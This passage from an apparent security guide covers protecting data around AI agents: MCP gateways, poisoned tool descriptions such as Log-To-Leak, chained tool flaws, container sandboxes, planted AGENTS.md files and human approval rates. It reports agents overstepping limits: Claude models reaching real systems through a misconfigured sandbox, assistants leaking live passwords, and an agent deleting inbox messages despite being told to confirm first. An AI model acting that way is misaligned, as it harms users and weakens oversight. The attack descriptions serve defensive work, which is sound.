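An attack is harder to notice if the agent also finishes the user's task. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests a malicious server whose tool description makes the agent call a logging tool after its last legitimate call. The logging tool receives the user's request, the name of the last server used, that server's response and the agent's answer.

The researchers used 555 tasks on five genuine servers: GitHub, Mapbox, PayPal, Yahoo Finance and a browser. Four models attempted the tasks with and without the malicious description, and the results with it are averages over five wordings. On GitHub's server, they were:

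| Model | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Tasks completed without the attack | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 71.9% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 72.1% | 50.6% |

GPT-5 couldn't make valid calls to two of the servers, which left 18 combinations of model and server. The attack succeeded in 62.6% to 100% of runs, depending on the combination. When it succeeded, 77% to 96% of the logged fields were accurate. Task completion changed by less than seven percentage points in 16 of the 18 combinations, so failed tasks would not usually have alerted users to the attack.

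All four models are old, and newer ones may resist better, as GPT-5.5 did in the CaMeL test. The attack also worked in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the researchers tried only one configuration of each.

Classifiers did badly at recognising the malicious tool descriptions. One detector missed all 100. Another caught 91 but also flagged 136 of 159 genuine descriptions (85.5%), probably because genuine descriptions also instruct the agent when and how to use a tool. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor, caught 11%.

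Pinning doesn't help if the description was already malicious when a careless reviewer approved it, but the transfer rule still can. If no rule allows ticket text to go to the logging tool, the gateway blocks the call, however persuasive the description is. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of check on each call but didn't test it. The check would fail if the company had approved the malicious server as a monitoring service and allowed it to receive ticket text.

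### Flaws in server code

A server with an accurate description can still contain a flaw that attackers can exploit. In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) searched for such flaws with MCP-BiFlow, another static analysis program. It traces data from a tool's arguments to sensitive operations, such as shell commands and database queries, and from outside content or internal data to the tool's results. MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, while the best of four other analysers found 11.

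The researchers then ran it on 15,452 repositories, reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. Of these, 111 could let an attacker run code, five affected database queries and two let an attacker direct the server's web requests.

One of these servers provides a text editor that checks that a file path is absolute, then inserts the path into a shell command without sanitizing it. A gateway would accept the `path` argument as a valid string and let the call through. Another server downloads a report from an outside website and runs part of the response as code. The dangerous text never appears in the agent's call, so checking arguments can't catch it.

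The 87 servers are about 0.6% of the total, which is a minimum because the researchers reviewed only the highest-risk results. The study also provides little evidence about how often tool results leak data, since all 118 paths ended in code execution, a query or a web request.

### Flaws in combinations of tools

Some flaws appear only when an agent uses several tools together. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. Its system, SCAN-MCP, uses a language model to propose ways one tool's output or side effects could affect another, then applies fixed rules to discard implausible combinations. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains of tools.

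These reports are unconfirmed outside a sample of 100 servers, where the researchers reproduced 124 of 150 in a sandbox, including 19 of 20 chains. When they tried the last tool of each of these 19 chains alone, it never had the harmful effect. This is good evidence that reviewing each tool separately would have missed the chains. But the 19 chains came from only nine servers, all with fewer than 50 tools. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of all the chain reports, so the accuracy of those reports is unknown.

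In one confirmed chain, a server's command tool blocks dangerous commands, but its file tool can write anything. Because the command tool checks only the command's text, an attacker can write a forbidden command into a script and then run the script. In another, a browser server's tools for visiting a page, clicking and uploading can together send a local file to an attacker's website. The developer first considered this outside the project's security scope, but fixed the file handling about two weeks later.

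SCAN-MCP examines each server separately, so it wouldn't have found the WhatsApp attack, which needed two servers. A company has to use its own table of paths to look for chains across servers. The gateway can then block a dangerous combination of calls, such as writing a script and then running it in the same task, but only if it records earlier calls.

### What the July 2026 protocol changes

Since July 2026, a gateway has been able to read a call's operation and tool name from the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers. According to the announcement of the new version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), gateways can route and authorize requests using the headers alone. Körbächer gives the example of limiting each customer to ten database queries a minute, a rule that many companies previously found too hard to enforce.

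The gateway can block `send_email` completely, or limit how often an agent uses it, by reading only the headers. The transfer rule depends on the recipient and the text, so the gateway still has to read the body of any call that can send data out.

Relying on the headers also creates a risk, because a malicious client could put `search_wiki` in the header and `send_email` in the body. If the gateway checks only the header and the server acts only on the body, the email goes out unchecked. Under the current version, a server must reject a request whose header and body differ. Earlier versions have no such rule, so Model Context Protocol advises gateways that rely on these headers to reject requests with an older or missing version number.

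This check is easy to apply too narrowly. Körbächer's sample configuration applies it only to requests with a header for a European region. All other requests, including those from an older client that doesn't send the region header, go to a general route without the check. Körbächer calls the version rule illustrative, but someone who copied the whole example would leave this gap. The support company can avoid the problem by having the gateway compare the header with the body itself.

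The gateway also has to decode headers before applying a rule. Clients use Base64, a way of writing any text in plain characters, for values that a header can't otherwise carry. A rule for the region "São Paulo" would never match the encoded form.

The new version also has no sessions, so a gateway can't check a client once when it connects and trust its later calls. It has to inspect every call, as Kale (2026) points out in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*. A gateway that tracks what an agent has read, as SAMOS does, also needs a new way to tell which calls belong to the same task. Requests can include a trace identifier for this, but the client supplies it. A client that changed the identifier halfway through a task would appear to have read nothing, so the company should rely on the identifier only for clients it controls.

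Asking the user a question now takes two requests. A server that needs confirmation returns `input_required`, and the client sends the call again with the user's answer. The gateway must check the second request as carefully as the first, because its arguments may have changed.

Tool lists now also include how long clients may keep them and whether different users may share a copy. If a gateway stores a malicious tool description as "public", every client that uses the gateway can receive it until the copy expires. The gateway should store only definitions that match its registry and keep each user's private lists separate.

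### Calls that never reach the gateway

A network gateway doesn't receive calls to a local stdio server. An agent with a shell tool can also bypass the gateway by contacting an outside service with an ordinary command. The company can point each local server's entry in the host's configuration to a small program that forwards calls to the gateway, but only a sandbox can limit what the shell does.

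INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46555*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes another local route around a central gateway. Part of a WhatsApp MCP server accepted requests without a login from any program running under the user's account. Another MCP server on the machine could therefore send WhatsApp messages, or attach the user's private files to them, without going through the agent or the gateway. Version 0.2.1 fixed the flaw.

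For remote servers, the company can block calls that bypass the gateway. The mail server should accept only tokens that identify the gateway as the program making the request, so that it rejects direct calls from Dana's agent.

Data can also escape after the gateway has approved a call. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes this problem in a Slack server that Anthropic no longer maintains. An agent could post a message in a private channel containing a link with stolen data in its address. Slack then opened the link to create a preview, which sent the data to the website's owner. A rule that allowed posts to that channel would have let this happen. A company can turn off link previews or treat every web address in a message as another destination for data.

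### What a call doesn't reveal

A filter that searches for `oneill` won't find `b25laWxs`, the same name in Base64. The gateway can decode common formats before searching, but a model can also translate a name, describe the customer or spread the details across several messages. The `report_fault` tool avoids much of this problem because its fields are fixed.

The gateway also can't determine from a call alone where the model got the text. "Exports over 2 GB are failing" might come from a confidential ticket or a public help page. The NSA advises blocking or restricting forwarded arguments when their source is unclear. Following this advice strictly would block most of the support agent's emails, because the model writes them from everything in its context.

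A gateway can label the tool results that pass through it, but it doesn't receive what Dana types or what her agent reads from local files. The host has all three, so it is the better place to create the labels, which the gateway can then enforce. If Dana uses another company's agent that sends no labels, the gateway should treat each call as if it could contain anything she is allowed to read.

The NSA warned in May 2026 that MCP-aware security proxies "remain limited and are still maturing", and urged particular caution with sensitive data. The July revision has since made it easier to identify the tool in a call, but judging the text in the call is as hard as before.

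### One service with every credential

A gateway that attaches credentials needs access to every service behind it. An attacker who took over the support company's gateway could read tickets and customer records, send email and turn off the rules that would have blocked these actions. Without a gateway, the attacker might have to break into several servers to do as much.

Exchanging Dana's token for each call is safer than storing permanent passwords, because the gateway holds only short-lived tokens for people who are using it. An attacker could still misuse those tokens until they expire. The company can reduce the damage further by running separate gateways for customer data and web tools, and by copying the logs to a system that the gateway can't change.

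The gateway can also break down. If it then lets calls through unchecked, an attacker has a reason to crash it. It should block all calls instead, which means all the agents stop working until someone repairs the gateway.

### Gateway checks and server checks

The best place for a check is usually wherever the necessary information already is:

| Question | Where to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
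| Has the company approved this tool? | Gateway | One registry covers every server |
| May ticket text go to this supplier? | Gateway | It has the company's rules and the purpose of the task |
| May Dana open this ticket? | Ticket server | It has the permissions for each ticket |
| Can an argument change a shell command? | The MCP server's code | The gateway receives the argument but not the command |
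| Does the result include unneeded fields? | The MCP server's code | It can omit them before they leave the server |

Some rules are worth enforcing at both the gateway and the system the tool calls. If the mail server also checks recipients, it can stop an email that bypassed the gateway. Two copies of a rule can become inconsistent, so the company should generate both from the same file.

A company with five tools that it wrote itself could put all the rules in its servers instead of using a gateway. Each server would then need the ticket number, the purpose and the labels for every call. A gateway becomes more useful as the company adds servers whose code it can't change.

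## Protecting local files, passwords and keys

A gateway can't check what an agent reads from the disk of the machine it runs on. Coding agents read a lot from local disks because they run on engineers' laptops and on build servers, which automatically test and release software.

Suppose Sam, an engineer at the support company, asks a coding agent to find out why exports over 2 GB fail. The support agent had five tools, so someone could list what each one reached. Sam's agent has a shell, which can run any command. It normally runs under Sam's account, so the operating system lets it use almost everything Sam can.

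### What a coding agent can reach

| What the agent inherits | Example on Sam's laptop | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Files | SSH keys, and `.env` files in every project | Servers and databases |
| Environment variables | A cloud access key | The company's cloud account |
| Login sessions | GitHub's command-line tool | Sam's private repositories |
| Network | The company VPN | Internal pages that don't ask for a password |

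A `.env` file is a plain text file of settings, and developers often keep passwords in it.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed secrets, analysed machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through software packages. Its report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), found more than 10 secrets, such as passwords and keys, on 44% of the machines and more than 100 on 5%. The machines weren't a random sample, and 59% were build servers rather than personal computers. But build servers may be the greater worry, because they often hold the keys for releasing software to customers and nobody is watching when an agent there opens a file.

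Attackers have already used agents to search for secrets. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes malware that looked for a coding agent on the infected machine and told it to list files likely to contain GitHub tokens, cloud credentials or SSH keys. According to Docker, which makes container software, the malware came in a poisoned package and also infected build servers. The attackers didn't need the agent, because malware running under a user's account can read that user's files directly. A sandbox around the agent wouldn't stop malware that starts outside the sandbox.

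### How debugging exposes a password

A password can enter the context without an attacker. Sam's agent runs the export test, which fails because it can't connect to the database. The agent opens `.env` to check the database's address, and the password is on the next line. Opening the file was a sensible way to debug the problem, but the host now sends the password to the model provider. Endor Labs, a security company, warns that an agent may also copy a live token into new code. If Sam publishes that code, the token becomes public.

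Roleke tested how easily this happens by planting realistic fake secrets in six software projects. A proxy recorded everything Codex and Claude Code sent to their model providers. The prompt asked the agents only to look around the code and help with setup, yet each agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. Helping with setup gives an agent a reason to open configuration files, so other tasks may expose less. The test also counted a secret as leaked once it reached the model provider, which is less serious than sending it to a stranger.

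*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reports a worse case. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it collected the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. The assistant also said it had leaked production passwords and HR tokens after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. A model's account of its own actions can be wrong, so a company should check these claims against its logs. The behaviour is plausible, though, because a persistent engineer would also look elsewhere for a missing setting. The company's mistake was to keep live passwords where the assistant could read them during a code review.

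### An example configuration

Sam can avoid most of these exposures by running the whole agent in a container, which gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. This configuration for Docker also starts a test database and a proxy:

```yaml
services:
  agent:
    image: coding-agent:1.4
    user: "1500:1500"
    read_only: true
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    working_dir: /work
    volumes:
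      - ./export-clone:/work
      - ./export-clone/.git:/work/.git:ro
    tmpfs: [/tmp, /home/agent]
    environment:
      HOME: /home/agent
      MODEL_URL: http://proxy:8080/model
      PACKAGES_URL: http://proxy:8080/packages
      TICKET_URL: http://proxy:8080/ticket
      TEST_DB: postgres://test:test@test-db/exports
    networks: [inside]

  test-db:
    image: postgres:18
    environment:
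      POSTGRES_USER: test
      POSTGRES_PASSWORD: test
      POSTGRES_DB: exports
    networks: [inside]

  proxy:
    image: key-proxy:2.0
    volumes:
      - ./proxy-rules.yaml:/rules.yaml:ro
    networks: [inside, outside]

networks:
  inside:
    internal: true
  outside: {}
```

The `user` line runs the agent under an account number that isn't Sam's, and `cap_drop` removes special privileges such as changing the network settings.

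The `volumes` lines list the only folders from the laptop that the agent can open. `export-clone` is a fresh copy of the project from the company's code server. It doesn't include Sam's `.env` file, which he never uploaded, but someone should still scan the copy for old passwords before the agent starts. The agent can edit the code, so it could change a build script that Sam later runs with his full permissions. Sam should review the changes and run the tests inside the container. The `.git` folder is read-only because Git can automatically run commands stored there.

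A container doesn't inherit Sam's environment variables. It gets the ones listed under `environment` and any set in the image. The database password listed there works only for a test database with invented customers. The agent can use that database to generate a 2 GB export and reproduce the fault without seeing a patient's name.

The `inside` network has no route to the internet, so the agent has to use the proxy for anything beyond the test database. On Linux, a container on this network may still be able to reach services on the laptop itself, so Sam should check for those too. He also mustn't give the agent Docker's control socket, because any program that can use it can start a new container with access to the entire disk.

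### A proxy that holds the keys

The proxy's rules name each host the agent may contact. Real products have their own formats, but the rules could look like this:

```yaml
default: deny
routes:
  /model:
    to: https://api.model-provider.example/v1/responses
    methods: [POST]
    attach: model-token
  /packages:
    to: https://packages.support-company.example
    methods: [GET]
  /ticket:
    to: https://tickets.support-company.example/api/4812
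    methods: [GET]
    attach: ticket-token
```

To read ticket 4812, the agent sends a request without a credential to `/ticket`. The proxy checks the rule, gets a ten-minute token from the company's login service, adds it to the request and forwards the request over HTTPS. The agent receives only the ticket. This is like using placeholders for personal data, except that the model doesn't even need a placeholder.

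The proxy should also delete any credential the agent puts in a request. Suppose a malicious ticket contains an attacker's key for the model provider. The agent could use it to upload Sam's code to the attacker's account, and the list of approved hosts wouldn't block the request because the provider is on it. The proxy prevents this by replacing the attacker's key with the company's.

The proxy hides the token from the agent but doesn't stop the agent from using it. If `ticket-token` allowed deletion and the route accepted every method, an injected instruction could make the agent delete the ticket. The token needs narrow permissions as well as a short life. Databases and SSH don't use HTTP, so they need separate software to supply their credentials. A test database is simpler for Sam's task.

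### What remains when one layer fails

| What goes wrong | What the agent can now do | What still limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sam mounts his whole home folder | Read his SSH keys | The proxy has no route to an attacker's server |
| Someone puts the live database password in `environment` | Read the password | The agent can't connect to the live database |
| Someone adds a route to a public website | Send out the source code | The container holds no live passwords to send with it |
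| The ticket system repeats the token in an error message | Read a working token | It expires within ten minutes and can only read ticket 4812 |
| A flaw lets the agent out of the container | Read whatever it can reach outside | A virtual machine around the container, if there is one |

The boundary can fail if Sam mounts his home folder and someone has also added a public website, since both together can let his SSH keys leak. The configuration also lets the agent send anything it reads to the model provider, so the provider may receive the key or the password in the first two rows anyway.

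A mistake in the network settings can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. Sam's start-up script can catch this kind of mistake by trying to reach an unlisted host from inside the container, and exiting without starting the agent if the connection succeeds.

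Newer models may be less likely to exploit a hole in a sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this improvement in Anthropic's new model. Companies that use agents still need sandbox limits, because an agent may be following an attacker's instructions.

### Ignore files and written instructions

Many teams try to protect secrets with an ignore file, which lists files a program should skip. The most common one, `.gitignore`, only tells Git which new files to leave out of a repository, and doesn't stop any program from opening them.

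Some coding agents have their own ignore files. These may block the agent's file-reading tool, but they often don't block shell commands or tests the agent runs. If the export program prints its settings when it crashes, the password enters the context even though the agent never opened `.env`. Ignore files also can't protect environment variables, such as those in Udinmwen's case.

A written instruction such as "never read `.env`" works only if the model follows it and recognizes when a command will reveal the file's contents. An operating-system limit applies to every program the agent starts, regardless of why the agent started it. Sam's container has no copy of his `.env` file, so no command run inside it can print the file.

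Instructions and ignore files still help prevent wasted effort. An agent told that the live database is off limits is less likely to spend twenty minutes trying to connect to it.

### Why limits on files need limits on the network

Sam's agent has to read the company's source code, so even a perfect list of readable folders has to include it. If the agent can also contact any website, an instruction in a downloaded package could make it send the code to an attacker. The network also gives the agent access to data that isn't on the disk, such as an internal page open to anyone on the VPN. On a cloud build server, a request to an internal address may return the machine's credentials.

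Limiting only network access isn't enough either. An agent that can read Sam's SSH keys could copy one into a test file, which Sam might then publish with the rest of the project.

*Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes what can happen without either limit. In August 2026, a user asked Google's coding agent to make a small fix to garbled text in Telegram messages. The user had turned on network access and set approvals to "Always Accept". According to the post, the agent exposed secrets from the computer and contacted outside services unrelated to the task. This is one user's account, but it is plausible because the settings allowed both actions.

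A list of approved hosts can also be too broad. If it includes a public code-hosting site, the agent can send data to any repository there, including an attacker's. The proxy should therefore restrict paths and methods as well as host names, as the `/ticket` route does.

### Planted instruction files

Coding agents also read a file of standing instructions, often called `AGENTS.md`, from the folder where they start. It normally contains a team's advice on how to build and test its code.

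On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious `AGENTS.md` in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it made the agent change its own configuration, which could lead it to install malware or hand over its login token. Forever, which sells monitoring for agents, says its software blocked the agent's attempt to install `function-color`, a known malicious package, before any code ran.

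Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever suspects a website, because a web page can choose a file's name and contents and save it to the Downloads folder without a click. Operating systems restrict downloaded programs, but a text file doesn't trigger those restrictions. The researchers reproduced the whole attack on Codex, using the original file in an isolated virtual machine, and on Claude Code. This shows that a website could have planted the file, but there is no proof that this is what happened.

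Forever also reports that about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that the company's figures are unchecked and that its report is also advertising. He adds that since September, Claude Code has read `AGENTS.md` when a folder has no `CLAUDE.md`, the file it normally uses. One planted file can therefore work on both products.

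Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the file is working as designed. That seems too generous to the vendors. Operating systems usually mark files downloaded from the web, and an agent could check for that mark. It could also ask the user before following an instruction file it hasn't seen in that folder.

Sam doesn't have to wait for this. His agent starts in `/work` and can't see the Downloads folder. Its package requests go to the company's package server, which can exclude known malicious packages. The agent may still follow an outsider's `AGENTS.md` if the file arrives in the project itself, perhaps in a proposed code change. So the company should review changes to that file as carefully as changes to a build script, and keep the agent's settings where the agent can't edit them.

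### Local MCP servers

An MCP client starts a local server by running a command from a configuration file. An entry for the ticket system might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tickets": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "tickets-mcp@latest"],
      "env": {
        "TICKETS_KEY": "sk_live_51c8..."
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The command downloads a program and runs it with Sam's permissions. An attacker who can edit this entry, or persuade Sam to copy one from a website, can run any command the same way. If a client offers one-click installation, the Model Context Protocol requires it to show the exact command with every argument, warn that the command will run code on the computer, and wait for explicit approval. The client should also highlight suspicious parts of the command, such as a request for administrator rights or access to SSH keys.

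`@latest` downloads whatever version the developer published most recently, so the command that Sam approves today could run different code tomorrow. He should name a version that the company has reviewed. He also can't tell from the dialog what the program does, because even a harmless-looking command can start malicious software.

Model Context Protocol therefore advises clients to run local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges, and to let users grant extra folders or network access when a server needs them. Sam can't assume that his agent's built-in sandbox does this, as Codex's covers only its own shell tool. His container holds the whole host application, including any stdio server it starts. With the reviewed version installed in the container's image, the entry becomes:

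```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tickets": {
      "command": "/opt/mcp/tickets-mcp",
      "args": ["--url", "http://proxy:8080/ticket"]
    }
  }
}
```

The proxy adds the token, so the key is no longer in the file. But the agent can easily bypass any limits in the server's code by calling the same proxy address from its shell. Only limits on the token and the proxy's route are effective. If a server needs more access than the agent should have, it has to run in a separate container.

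A server that runs separately usually communicates over HTTP, so other programs may be able to call it. A web page in Sam's browser can sometimes reach a server on his machine by making the page's domain name point to that machine. Model Context Protocol recommends stdio where possible, because it allows only the client to access the server. Otherwise, the server should require a token or use a local socket that only certain accounts can open.

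### Passwords in configuration files

Putting a key in a configuration file, as in the original entry, is a common mistake. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files. Of the valid ones, 19.2% were Google API keys, the most common type, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings at 14%. A leaked connection string can expose a whole customer database, which is more serious than the charges a leaked search key may run up.

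The count shows that the mistake is widespread, but not what share of MCP users make it. GitGuardian (2026) partly blames server documentation, which often includes instructions to paste credentials directly into the file.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) lists several ways a configuration file can leak even if it isn't public. Malware can look in the predictable places where applications keep these files, and a flaw in unrelated software may let an attacker read them. Other users of a shared machine can open a file if its permissions are too loose, and backup software may copy it to the cloud.

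Agents' other files can hold secrets too. On the blog ironPeak, a security engineer describes approving commands in Claude Code without reading them closely. The tool saved the commands, including the database passwords and API keys in them, to a settings file, which the engineer then committed to a repository. Radware's *The New .env* reports leaked keys in instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so a search of the usual setup guides would have missed it.

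The company can scan these files before anyone uploads them, but it's safer to keep secrets out of them. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* recommends temporary OAuth tokens kept in a vault (a program that stores secrets and controls access to them). The client refers to the tokens in the vault instead of storing them in its configuration. If a server accepts only a permanent key, a start-up script can fetch the key from the vault and pass it only to that server. This keeps the key out of backups and repositories, but an agent running under the same account may still find it in the server's memory or environment.

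An exposed key still works after someone deletes it from a file, so its owner also has to cancel it at the service that issued it. GitGuardian rechecked valid secrets it had found in public repositories in 2022, and 64% still worked four years later.

### Choosing a sandbox

A container is only one way to isolate an agent:

| Method | Files the agent can usually reach | Usual network access | Main cost |
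|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox built into the agent | Depends on the product and version | Depends on the product and version | Little setup, but it may not cover MCP servers |
| Separate account | Any file open to other accounts | Everything the machine can reach | Sam and the agent can't always edit each other's files |
| Container | Its image and the folders someone mounts | The whole internet | Someone must install the project's tools in the image |
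| Virtual machine | Its own disk and any shared folders | The whole internet | More memory and another operating system to update |

None of the last three restricts outgoing traffic by default, so an agent moved into a container can still send data out unless the network settings also change. Engineers notice network restrictions most, because the agent will fail to download a package or read an outside manual until someone adds a route. In the first weeks this may happen several times a day. The company can reduce the delay by preparing one list of allowed routes for each programming language, so that engineers don't each have to write their own.

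A built-in sandbox is the easiest option to adopt, and it is much safer than having no sandbox. But it is part of the same product as the agent, and one bug can remove its restrictions. VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* describes two flaws that undermined Claude Code's network restrictions. In one, the sandbox library failed to enforce its network rules under certain settings. VPNCentral recommends adding controls outside the agent's process, such as firewall rules, a proxy or a disposable virtual machine. The proxy in Sam's configuration is one such control and would still block an unlisted host if the built-in sandbox failed.

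Containers share the laptop's kernel, or the kernel of Docker's virtual machine on a Mac or Windows laptop, so a kernel flaw could let a malicious program escape the container. The support company can accept this risk for its own code and use a separate virtual machine when an engineer asks an agent to examine a stranger's code.

On a build server, the company can use a new virtual machine for each job and delete it afterwards. The agent's job should have no keys for releasing software. The agent proposes a change, an employee reviews it, and a separate job without an agent then uses the keys to release it.

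## Deciding when a person must approve a transfer

If 50 support employees each have an agent that makes 40 tool calls a day, a policy engine that requires a person's approval for every call will generate 50 × 40 = 2,000 requests a day. At ten seconds each, answering them takes more than five and a half hours of staff time, mostly for harmless calls such as reading a ticket the employee has just opened. If only 3% of calls require approval, the total is 2,000 × 0.03 = 60 requests a day, or about one per employee.

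### Which calls deserve a question

Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't prescribe an interface. The previous version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), advises clients to ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and to show the user a tool's inputs before calling it. The company still has to decide which operations count as sensitive.

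Microsoft suggests asking when an action might reveal information to someone who didn't already have access to it. Two other kinds of call deserve a question: those whose effects nobody can undo, and those that the written rules don't settle. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order for these checks. Software applies the "deny" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and sends whatever remains to a person. In the support company, this could give:

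| Call | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket Dana has opened | Allow | Dana can already read it |
| Send the supplier an error message without names | Allow | A rule covers this recipient and these fields |
| Tell the supplier a customer's name | Ask | The supplier is a new reader, and no rule settles the case |
| Send a customer their contract details | Ask | Nobody can recall the email if the address is out of date |
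| Post on the public status page | Ask | Anyone can copy the post before the company removes it |
| Put a customer record into a web search | Deny | No task requires it |

The supplier is also a new reader of the error message, but the tickets' owner has already approved that transfer by writing a rule. Asking about the web search would only give Dana a chance to approve it by mistake. Similarly, Claude Code's automatic reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

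The policy engine has to enforce the approval step, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

### User approval and owner consent

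In Microsoft's inbox example, the agent isn't allowed to send Marco the reply on its own, so it might ask Alex. Alex can confirm that he wants to send the message, but whoever owns the sales figures must decide whether Marco may see them early, because Alex has permission only to read them, not to release them.

The support company has to make the same distinction. Suppose the agent is about to tell the hosting supplier that the apostrophe in "O'Neill Dental" breaks the export. The head of support owns the tickets and has authorised support staff to release a customer's name when a fault depends on it, so Dana can approve this message. If the supplier then asks for the patient file, neither Dana nor the head of support has the authority to release it. The dental practice would have to decide, and the law might limit its choice. Dana's dialog should then have an option to forward the request,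 but no button that sends the file.

User approval is even less useful as a safeguard when the user is a customer. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) point out that a customer service agent serves people with conflicting goals, so one user's wishes must not determine what it may do. They cite a June 2026 report that hackers had used Meta's support bot to seize Instagram accounts. Asking for confirmation wouldn't have helped, because the hackers would have been confirming their own requests.

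Owners are often busy or away, so they should turn answers they give repeatedly into written rules.

### How often people say yes

Users accept nearly all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an acceptance rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so these figures don't prove that users are careless.

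A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's classifier, a model that reviews commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

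Developers describe their own behavior more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. They found that 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Yan tested people who don't work in software. In a simulated day, an agent proposed 11 actions that the user's tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Their overall block rate for excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower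 than the first group's. No real money or data was at stake, and Yan added some participants to the second group without random assignment. Still, the result is a reason not to use "ask" to avoid deciding in advance what to allow.

### Reducing the number of questions

Sandboxes, automatic reviewers and labels can reduce how often a person is asked to approve an action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports the effect of a sandbox that limits both file and network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Codex agent that reviews any action outside the sandbox. Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals agents needed on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks.

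| Method | Reduction | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 84% fewer requests | Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code |
| Automatic review outside a sandbox | From 720 stops to 3 | A snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI |
| Labels | From 48.2 approvals to 32.4 | AgentDojo tasks with o3-mini, averaged over five runs |
| Labels and hidden variables (FIDES) | From 48.2 approvals to 18.8 | The same tasks and model |

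The figures for labels include only tasks the agent completed and assume that a person would have approved every request. They measure interruptions, so they don't show whether people would make better decisions if they were interrupted less often.

An 84% reduction like the sandbox's would still leave the support company with 320 questions a day, or more than six per employee. The company would also need written rules for its routine transfers to get down to 60. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly recommends that if too many ordinary actions need review, the boundary should be fixed before the reviewer is taught to approve them.

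Automatic review leaves most of the decisions to a model, which can get them wrong. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls but missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one.

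### What a person can add

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that agents need human decisions. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user would object to, and even a perfect model can't supply what's missing. An attacker who misleads the agent may also be able to mislead a model that reviews its calls. All 21 production systems in their study relied on people for some security decisions, and 15 prompted them for approval while the agent worked.

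That survey dates from April 2026, before Claude Code began using its classifier by default, but the argument about missing information still holds. Dana may know that the contact listed for O'Neill Dental left the practice last week, but the rule can't catch the mistake because the address still matches the customer record.

People also seem to pay more attention to some approval requests than others. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may often reject a plan because they want a different solution, not because they noticed a danger, but they are clearly reading the plans.

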